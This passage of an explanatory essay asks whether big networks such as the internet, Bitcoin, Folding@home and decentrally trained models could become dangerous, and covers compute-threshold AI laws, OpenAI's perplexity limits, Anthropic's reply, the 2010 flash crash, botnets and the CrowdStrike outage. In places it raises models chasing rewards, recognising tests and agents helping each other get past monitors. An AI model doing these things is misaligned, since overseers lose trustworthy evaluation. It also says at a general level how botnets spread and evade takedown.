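That also affects the fourth premise. The premise is true more or less by definition if being "part of a global brain" only means being a node, but it needs further argument if it means being part of a larger mind. Schneider herself doubts that using a laptop makes it part of the user's mind, and she thinks a well-integrated brain implant would be a much clearer case.

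### Consciousness is a separate question

Talk of the internet waking up suggests that it would have experiences. Schneider does not claim this. A system's abilities are separate from whether it feels anything. A chess program can beat everyone alive while presumably feeling nothing, and a newborn baby feels a lot though it can do very little.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks what follows if we apply the usual standards for consciousness to a group. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be, however odd their bodies. Schwitzgebel imagines one species with detachable limbs that think together by exchanging light signals across the sea. Another species looks like woolly mammoths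 and enjoys Shakespeare, but has ten million insects instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, a conscious being can have parts that are physically separate or are themselves animals.

Schwitzgebel then compares the United States with a brain. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, which makes about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. The country has about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> people, and a human eye has about 10<sup>8</sup> light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. He agrees that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download presumably feels nothing. The information probably has to serve coordinated responses to the world. The United States responds in this way too. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts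 its members, and its agencies watch for dangerous asteroids. He thinks it responds at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might not be conscious because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel replies that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come from one subsystem of its brain. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists another way to reject the conclusion. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that Kammerer's principle seems ad hoc and may not even rule out consciousness in groups that actually exist. He is also unsure of his own conclusion, and allows that his argument may only challenge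 materialists to find a better criterion.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives much less support to the idea of group minds. As Schwitzgebel describes it, the theory holds that consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, so even a light sensor might have a tiny amount. But when one such system sits inside another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Two people in conversation integrate far more information within their own heads than between them, so the pair has no experience of its own. The same presumably applies to billions of people connected by the internet.

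Schwitzgebel thinks this rule has absurd consequences. A large enough election, organised in the right way, could integrate more information than any voter's brain. One extra postal vote might then make all the voters lose consciousness, even though they kept behaving exactly as before.

Whether a network is conscious has little bearing on whether it is dangerous, since a system that feels nothing could still plan to stay switched on, and a conscious one might be harmless. Schwitzgebel's description of the United States is still a useful comparison, because the internet has far less of the coordination he points to.

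### What the internet does as a whole

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that use the same rules, or protocols, to exchange data. A computer cuts a message into packets and puts the destination address on each one. A router reads the address, looks it up in a table and passes the packet on. Neighbouring networks exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and each network's operator decides which routes to prefer, often for commercial reasons.

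| What happens | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Where a packet goes next | The router's table and the preferences its owner has set |
| How fast a computer sends data | Usually a rule on that computer, which slows it down when packets go missing |
| Which video someone sees next | A company's recommendation program |
| What an article says | The person or AI model that wrote it |
| Whether a country stays connected | Mostly its network operators and its government |

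The protocols account for only the first two rows, and even there the owners have a say.

The internet does have a little unity. Millions of computers share crowded links without anyone in charge, and engineers can describe the outcome as the solution to a single optimisation problem. But each computer follows its own rule, which stays the same whatever the others do. Jørgensen and colleagues' result about parts with unchanging policies suggests that such a collection is an agent only in the trivial sense that a stone is.

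People have to change the protocols, and they don't act as one either. In the 1990s, engineers published a replacement for the internet's address system because the old one was going to run out of addresses. A large share of traffic still uses the old system, since each network's operators decide when to switch.

Rerouting looks more like a goal. When a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, routers usually find other paths and most of the data keeps arriving, which resembles the persistence used to test for goals. However, the network's owners can stop it. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect, and most of Egypt went offline for about five days. Routers abroad removed the dead routes from their tables and dropped the traffic. They did not restore the connections, though some Egyptians got around the shutdown by dialling foreign providers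 over ordinary phone lines.

Everything else depends on whether users count as parts of the internet. If they do, as Vinge and Heylighen suggest, the network can do nearly anything that people can do, but it is no more unified than humankind, since it includes both sides of most wars and lawsuits. Without the users and their programs, the network is much more orderly but only delivers packets. AI agents might eventually give it both broad abilities and order, since they can do many kinds of work and may be easier to coordinate than people. Some agents already have their own social networks.

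## Bitcoin, Folding@home and laws that count computing power

Bitcoin and Folding@home link machines to calculate, whereas the internet mostly moves data between machines. In April 2020 Folding@home had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, and Bitcoin's machines now make about a thousand billion billion guesses a second. If size alone could make a network intelligent, these two should have been among the first to become intelligent.

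### What a Bitcoin miner does

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank. Computers around the world keep a shared record of every payment and add new payments to it in batches called blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by guessing. Each miner takes a short summary of the new block, attaches a number it can change freely, and runs the result through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any data into a random-looking number. If the output is below a target, the miner wins and its owner receives 3.125 new bitcoins. If not, the miner changes the attached number and tries again.

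*What Is Hash Rate?*, an explainer, points out that miners have to use trial and error because nobody can predict a hash. A failed guess gives no clue about what to try next, so even after a billion failures, a miner is no closer to winning and has nothing useful to pass on to the others.

Miners don't announce how fast they are guessing, but anyone can estimate the total. The difficulty, D, sets how many guesses a block takes on average, and a block should take ten minutes, or 600 seconds:

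$$\text{guesses per second} = \frac{D \times 2^{32}}{600}$$

On 16 October 2026 the difficulty rose to about 1.406 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which means about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> guesses for each block and 10<sup>21</sup> guesses (1,000 exahashes) a second. *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (Exame, 2026) also gives a seven-day average just above 1,000 exahashes a second, the highest since March. Daily estimates that week ranged from about 940 to 1,080 because luck affects how quickly blocks arrive. One Antminer S21 XP, a mining machine that makes about 270 trillion guesses a second, would take roughly 70 years on average to find a block.

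Adding miners doesn't let Bitcoin handle more payments. Every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, the software resets the target so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes. With a thousand times as many miners, each block would take a thousand times as many guesses. The added miners do the same guessing as the rest, but they make the record safer, because anyone who wants to rewrite it needs more guessing power than all the other miners put together.

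The machines couldn't switch to other work either. Coin Turk's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026) explains that miners use chips called ASICs, which are built specially for mining. The hash function is part of the circuit, so the chip is extremely efficient at hashing but cannot load a different program. It also doesn't do decimal arithmetic, which AI models need, so claims that Bitcoin is many times more powerful than a supercomputer don't mean much.

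Mining companies that want to move into AI can keep their buildings and power connections, but they need different chips. CoinGeek's *BTC miners see little light ahead at the end of 2025’s tunnel* (2025) quotes an analyst's prediction that some would "unplug their mining machines and put up AI data centers". By October 2026, according to Exame, the listed companies' hash rate had fallen by 23% while their quarterly revenue from AI and similar computing had risen by 52%. Some of their old machines may have gone to smaller miners, who still use them to mine.

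Of the six tests, Bitcoin does worst on whether people can stop it. China had more miners than any other country when it banned mining in 2021. The worldwide hash rate fell by about half within weeks, then recovered by the end of the year as miners set up elsewhere. The miners who moved or expanded wanted the rewards that others had given up, and the rule that resets the target is simple arithmetic. The software had no information about the ban, so the recovery was not the system defending itself, though it could look that way. A government that wanted to shut Bitcoin down would have to deal with many determined people, which is difficult in a different way from outwitting a machine.

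### What a Folding@home volunteer's computer does

Folding@home has used volunteers' computers to study proteins since 2000. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape and keeps moving afterwards, and its movements affect how it works and which drugs can attach to it. To simulate this movement, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating even a microsecond takes around 500 million steps.

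The steps have to happen in order, so a million computers would normally be little help. Folding@home gets around this by starting many short simulations from different shapes. Each volunteer's computer downloads one piece of work, runs it for some hours and sends back the result, without needing to contact any other volunteer's computer.

The researchers then combine the results in a statistical model. They sort the protein's shapes into groups, called states, and count how often a short run that starts in one state ends in another. If p<sub>t</sub> lists the probability of each state at time t, and the table T holds the measured chances of moving between states during a run of length τ, then

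$$p_{t+\tau} = p_t\, T$$

Applying T repeatedly shows what the protein does over much longer periods. Suppose 10,000 one-microsecond runs start with the protein closed and 10 end with it open. The chance of opening is then 0.001 per microsecond, so the protein takes about 1,000 microseconds to open on average, even though no run covers more than one. The method assumes that the protein's next state depends only on its present state, which is roughly true if the researchers choose the states well.

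When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Folding@home grew from tens of thousands of active devices to more than a million. In April 2020 it announced a peak of about 2.4 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second). A stricter count would be lower, because the project counts some operations on graphics chips as several, since an ordinary processor would need several to do the same job. Researchers used this power to simulate the virus's spike protein opening, and found more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might attach.

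That is useful science, but people chose the proteins, wrote the software and worked out what the results meant. The closest thing to learning in the network is that its servers can use earlier results to select which shapes to simulate next. Folding@home is also much easier to stop than Bitcoin, because the project hands out all the work from its own servers and every volunteer can quit.

Unlike mining chips, the volunteers' computers can run other software, so they could in principle run AI if their owners agreed (or if someone hijacked them, as criminals do to build botnets). But a large AI model would not fit in the memory of a typical home computer, and the machines would have to exchange far more data than they did for Folding@home. Folding@home's 2.4 exaFLOPS were the sum of a million computers working separately, whereas a supercomputer with the same total could have applied all of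 it to a single problem.

### Training an AI model on scattered computers

AI models can be trained over the ordinary internet. In March 2026 a project called Templar published Covenant-72B, then the largest model from an open training run of this kind. Anyone could join or leave during the run, but taking part required a server with several high-end AI chips rather than a home computer. A system based on a blockchain, like Bitcoin's record of payments, checked contributions and paid for them.

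A language model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text and works out how to change each parameter to make its predictions a little better. When many computers train one model, they have to keep combining their changes, or each will end up with a different model.

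In a data centre, the chips share their changes to the model every few seconds. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, so a full set of changes at four bytes each is 288 gigabytes. A home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second would take 32 hours to send one set. In Templar's method, each participant trains alone for a while, then sends only the most important changes in compressed form. This cuts the data more than a hundredfold, so the home connection could send it in under 20 minutes.

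The total amount of computing was modest. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Folding@home at its peak did that many operations every two and a third days. It kept this up for months and produced a great deal of knowledge about proteins, but it had no ability to use language. Covenant-72B can write letters, summarise articles and answer questions about history, roughly as well as a good open model from 2023. The network that trained it was similar to Folding@home, with scattered machines, many owners and slow links. The results differed because of the software, which in Covenant-72B's case was building a general model of text.

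Covenant-72B is far from superintelligent and was years behind the best models when it came out. The finished model fits on one server and would work just as well if every computer that helped train it were switched off. So even here, the general ability belongs to the model rather than the worldwide network.

### Laws that count operations

Computing power is a poor guide to what Bitcoin or Folding@home can do, but governments use it as a warning sign for AI by counting the operations that go into training a model.

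The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the model could do serious harm on a large scale. If a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the law presumes it is powerful enough to belong in this group. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is an exception.

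The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in this group. The Act lists factors to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, the results of ability tests, how well the model learns new tasks, how independently it can act, which tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. This list is much closer to the six tests than a count of operations is.

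California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about their models' risks and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10<sup>26</sup>, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

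The order also required owners to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for training AI. The reporting requirement therefore depended on whether the machines could work closely together, as well as on how many operations they could do.

If we forget for a moment that these rules are about AI, we can ask how long Folding@home would have taken to reach each threshold at its peak speed. For the European one, the answer is

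$$\frac{10^{25}}{2.4 \times 10^{18}} \approx 4.2 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 48 \text{ days}$$

| Rule | Threshold | Folding@home at its 2020 peak |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 48 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 16 months |
| 2023 US order, biological models | 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Under 12 hours |
| 2023 US order, clusters | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Never, since its peak was about a fortieth of this |

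Yet none of these rules would have applied to Folding@home, however long it ran, because it simulated molecules rather than training a model. Bitcoin is an even more extreme case. California's law counts operations on whole numbers as well as decimals, and each guess by a Bitcoin miner takes a few thousand whole-number operations, so the network passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than a minute. A large mining site alone could exceed the US order's figure for clusters, but its machines don't need fast links and can't train AI.

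The laws use the amount of computing that goes into training a general AI model as a rough estimate of how capable the model will be, so they do not treat size as dangerous in general.

### Whether the count is a good warning sign

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts. Ability tests need a model to test, and the model may score below its real ability. The count is also easy to work out and fairly hard to fake, since large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity. A threshold based on it exempts most small companies, which can't afford to train models near that size. With similar methods and data, more computing usually produces a more capable model.

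But the methods keep improving, so the same number of operations produces more ability every year. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>.

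David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is too low. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he says that a draft bill that uses it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that compliance costs would favour the big laboratories.

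Sacks has a point about costs, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year. But his comparison with leading models is weaker now that we know how little computing many of the Claude models needed. McCandlish's statement covers most of those models, but not all, so the largest may well have used more. A lower threshold combined with a revenue test, like the one California uses for its stricter duties, would solve much of the cost problem.

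The disclosure is a bigger problem for plans to control AI by monitoring large data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan to make new training methods public, which assumes that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If a powerful model needs less computing than the plan assumes, smaller clusters that nobody monitors might be enough. Training across many sites makes monitoring harder still. The 2023 order's definition of a cluster would not have covered a run like Covenant-72B's, because the machines were not in one building.

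The thresholds in these laws also leave out how many copies of a model are running, because they measure only the operations used to train it. A model that took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train is below both thresholds whether one copy is helping a student with an essay or a million copies are working together on a cyberattack. The European list of other criteria includes independence, tools and number of users, so it could cover some of this, but only if someone notices the problem and acts on it.

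Counting computing power seems worth keeping as an early filter, because it lets officials decide with very little effort which developers to question first. But it is a bad way to decide that a system is safe, and it gets worse as training becomes more efficient.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction instead

OpenAI has suggested a measure based on what a model can do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. To measure a model against these limits, they would use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and they call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ.

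Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Take the sentence "She put the kettle on and made a cup of". A good model gives a high probability to "tea", a lower one to "coffee" and almost none to "gravel". If the next word is "tea", the model gets a good score for that word. The test repeats this over a large amount of text and averages the results:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

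N is the number of tokens in the test, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to this score. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities that came with each score. The middle column below converts the scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

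| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects major new abilities |

The differences look tiny, probably because much of any computer program is easy to predict. Nearly every model predicts closing brackets correctly, so the gains have to come from the difficult parts. OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score, which limits how much anyone can learn from the last row.

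Scores have also started to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

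Perplexity avoids some of the problems with counting operations. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the count falls by nine-tenths but the perplexity stays the same. Perplexity also distinguishes Covenant-72B, whose perplexity anyone can measure, from Bitcoin and Folding@home, which have none because they don't predict text.

Perplexity has problems of its own, and OpenAI admits several. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions that developers use different test data, that a score does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Developers also split text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of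 Intelligence* that Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued against a limit based on perplexity alone. Perplexity reflects the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing well on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. This can make a model far more capable while hardly changing its perplexity.

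*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 is much more capable than GPT-4o. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that perplexity tends to show a model's minimum capability but does not show its maximum.

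He also expects developers to find ways to manipulate the score once it matters, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They might also train smaller models to predict text and then rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. That could be less safe, because a model rewarded for the wrong things may learn to chase the reward instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger recent models did slightly better than its smaller ones on an automated check for bad behaviour, which gives this argument some support. But Kaplan acknowledges that models are getting better at recognising tests, so the result is hard to interpret.

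The table is convincing, and relying on perplexity alone would be a mistake, but OpenAI never proposed that. Both of its articles call for other measurements too, and Kaplan supports publishing perplexity scores, so the two companies are closer than some of the news reports suggest. They mainly disagree about which measure should come first. Kaplan would look at ability after all training, whether a model can get past the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also put outside auditors inside the companies to check the results.

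Those measures would also work better for groups of AI agents. A thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, even if together they can do things that one copy can't. An auditor could instead give the whole group a difficult job, or watch whether its members help one another get past a monitor.

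## A market crash, a botnet and a failed software update

In the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, hundreds of billions of dollars in share value disappeared within minutes and came back almost as fast, though no news could explain either move. Yet the trading programs involved were narrow and mostly quite simple. No one could have foreseen the crash by counting operations or measuring perplexity.

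A network can do great harm without being intelligent. The 2010 market crash came from the way many programs and people reacted to one another. A botnet does harm because someone misuses it, and a security company's faulty update in July 2024 did harm by accident.

### Programs selling to programs

The standard account of the crash comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with investors already nervous about Europe, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company owned a lot of shares and sold the contracts to protect itself against a fall, since the seller of an E-mini gains when the index drops.

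It left the selling to a program that aimed to match 9% of the trading over the previous minute, whatever the price. If V<sub>t−1</sub> is the number of contracts that everyone traded in the last minute, then the program's sales in the next minute are roughly

$$s_t = 0.09 \times V_{t-1}$$

This rule makes sense when heavy trading means there are plenty of willing buyers, but that afternoon there weren't. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and resell within moments and try never to hold much. Once they had as many contracts as they wanted, they began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

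Each of those trades added to the volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then trade among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, even though nobody new wants to buy.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale of 75,000 contracts begins |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | Share prices across the market fall by 5% to 6% |
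| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain, under 1% of that morning's level, and the exchange's computers pause E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts and the price steadies |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sell for one cent |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their level before the drop |

The pause was an automatic safety feature that came on when a chain of sell orders was about to push the price too far at once. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and the pause gave buyers a chance to come back.

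The pause covered only the E-mini, so many individual shares kept falling. Some firms were required to keep an offer in the market at all times, and used placeholders, such as a bid of one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. When the real buyers withdrew, the exchanges' computers matched sellers with the placeholders. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

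### Arguments about the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the focus on the fund's sale. It said that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its customer and its market, but the second figure fits the regulators' count, in which the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused.

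The high-frequency traders don't look like clear culprits either. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares how the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts traded on the day of the crash and over the three days before. Their trading followed the same pattern as prices fell, so the programs were working normally. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 in a market that had run out of buyers. Shortly before the pause they sold off about 2,000, and the price dropped sharply again.

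In 2015 US authorities blamed the crash on Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, accusing him of placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. According to the CFTC, a program had kept close to $200 million of these orders on the market for over two hours before the drop. Sarao later admitted contributing to the imbalance. He spent four months in jail after his arrest, and in 2020 a judge added a year of home detention, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports.

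Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order records to the millisecond and found it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His fake orders sat far from the current price, where orders had almost no effect on what happened next. Like the regulators, they think the big sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the fall. They are less sure about the recovery. Some price reports for a large share fund were arriving up to 90 seconds late, and prices began to recover right after the system started labelling those reports as late. Perhaps traders came back because they could trust their data again. If so, the five-second pause was at most part of the reason prices recovered.

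Another theory is that the links between markets failed first. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen found that prices for the same shares diverged across exchanges just before the crash. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen calls the fund a victim, estimates that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at bad prices, and says that the cause is still not understood. The early warning signs are also disputed. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, say their measure of trouble in the order flow rose for hours and days beforehand, but *VPIN and the Flash Crash* finds that the measure reached its record high only after the crash.

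None of these accounts describes a program or group of programs trying to crash the market. Sarao wanted to move prices a little and, as Aldrich and colleagues argue, could not have foreseen a collapse. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulates a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and flash crashes occur without anyone planning them. They happen when the fast traders use up the market's offers and all sell at once while the slow traders are mostly trying to buy.

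### Six hundred thousand cameras and routers

A botnet is a collection of devices that someone has secretly infected and can control remotely. Most owners never notice. The operator's usual attack is a distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which all the devices send traffic to one target until real visitors can't get through.

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, consisted mainly of home routers, security cameras and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. Each infected device searched the internet for others like it, so the botnet grew without further effort from its makers. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at 600,000 in late November, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) were struck by how simple the method was,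 since beginners' techniques had gathered enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended sites in the world.

The Mirai botnet spread by itself but attacked only on command. One of its targets was Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for much of a day in October 2016 many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix. The attackers were probably targeting a gaming service and may not have expected the wider outage.

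Botnets have grown a lot since then:

| Botnet | Infected devices | A large attack, in terabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 | Over 1 |
| Aisuru and its successor KimWolf, 2025 | 1 to 4 million | 31.4 |
| The largest one that Qrator Labs tracks, early 2026 | 13.5 million | Over 2 |

The attack of 31.4 terabits a second carried about as much data as six million people streaming high-definition video. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) reports that it lasted only 35 seconds and that the botnet had infected more than two million Android devices, mostly cheap televisions. The figures in the last row come from TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*. That botnet had grown tenfold in about a year, but its attack was a fifteenth the size of the record one. The operators may have used only some of their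 devices, or the devices may have had slow connections. Either way, the number of machines is a poor guide to how much damage a botnet does.

People clearly chose the harm that botnets such as Aisuru caused. In March 2026 the US Justice Department and its partners disrupted Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according to court documents cited in Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). The operators also sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims.

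It is less clear whether a botnet resists correction. Mirai removed rival malicious software from the devices it infected and blocked the route it had used to get in. Its creators had written these steps, which look like self-defence, in advance, and it would have done the same on any device. Restarting a camera normally removed Mirai, but another infected device could then find the camera and reinfect it. Changing the password prevented this permanently. By the end of February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices, and three young men pleaded guilty later that year to creating it.

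The operators do the adapting. Mirai's makers published its code, and other people still use it to build their own versions. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that researchers found this August. Police usually cut off a botnet by seizing the servers that send out its orders, so some criminals now post the orders on a public blockchain, which has no single server to seize.

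Police work has still had some effect, according to Woollacott's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (2026), but the attacks that do happen have become more intense. Antipov's *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted more than 930 extremely large attacks in half a year. The number of attacks rose again in the third quarter, when Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million of the most common type, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

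### One bad file

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an attack. Because criminals keep changing their methods, CrowdStrike often sends Falcon new instructions about what to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one such update, which crashed the Windows computers that installed it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations.

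The update used 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first piece, it read past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed. A checking program had approved the update, and CrowdStrike had not run the test that would have caught the problem.

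An error of this kind in an ordinary program closes only that program. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can monitor everything that happens on the computer, and an error in the kernel stops the whole machine. Falcon also loads early each time the computer starts, so many machines crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of Windows computers, but large organisations were especially likely to have bought Falcon. Television stations went off the air, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals called off appointments, as The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports.

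Shared software turned one company's mistake into a worldwide failure. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different security program, and on any given day each program has a one in 1,000 chance of a disastrous update. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all ten hospitals fail on the same day is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{10} = 10^{-30}$$

which is practically zero. If all ten use the same program, the chance is one in 1,000. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, at 0.01 a day, but with shared software they all come at once. A single failed hospital can send its patients to the next one, and that doesn't work if the next one has failed too. (A million AI agents running on the same model could have this weakness as well.)

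CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't installed it yet, but a machine that crashes before it can go online can't download a correction. Technicians had to start many of the machines one at a time in a limited mode and delete the bad file. The computers were hard to repair because they had stopped working, not because they did anything to avoid repair. More than 97% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

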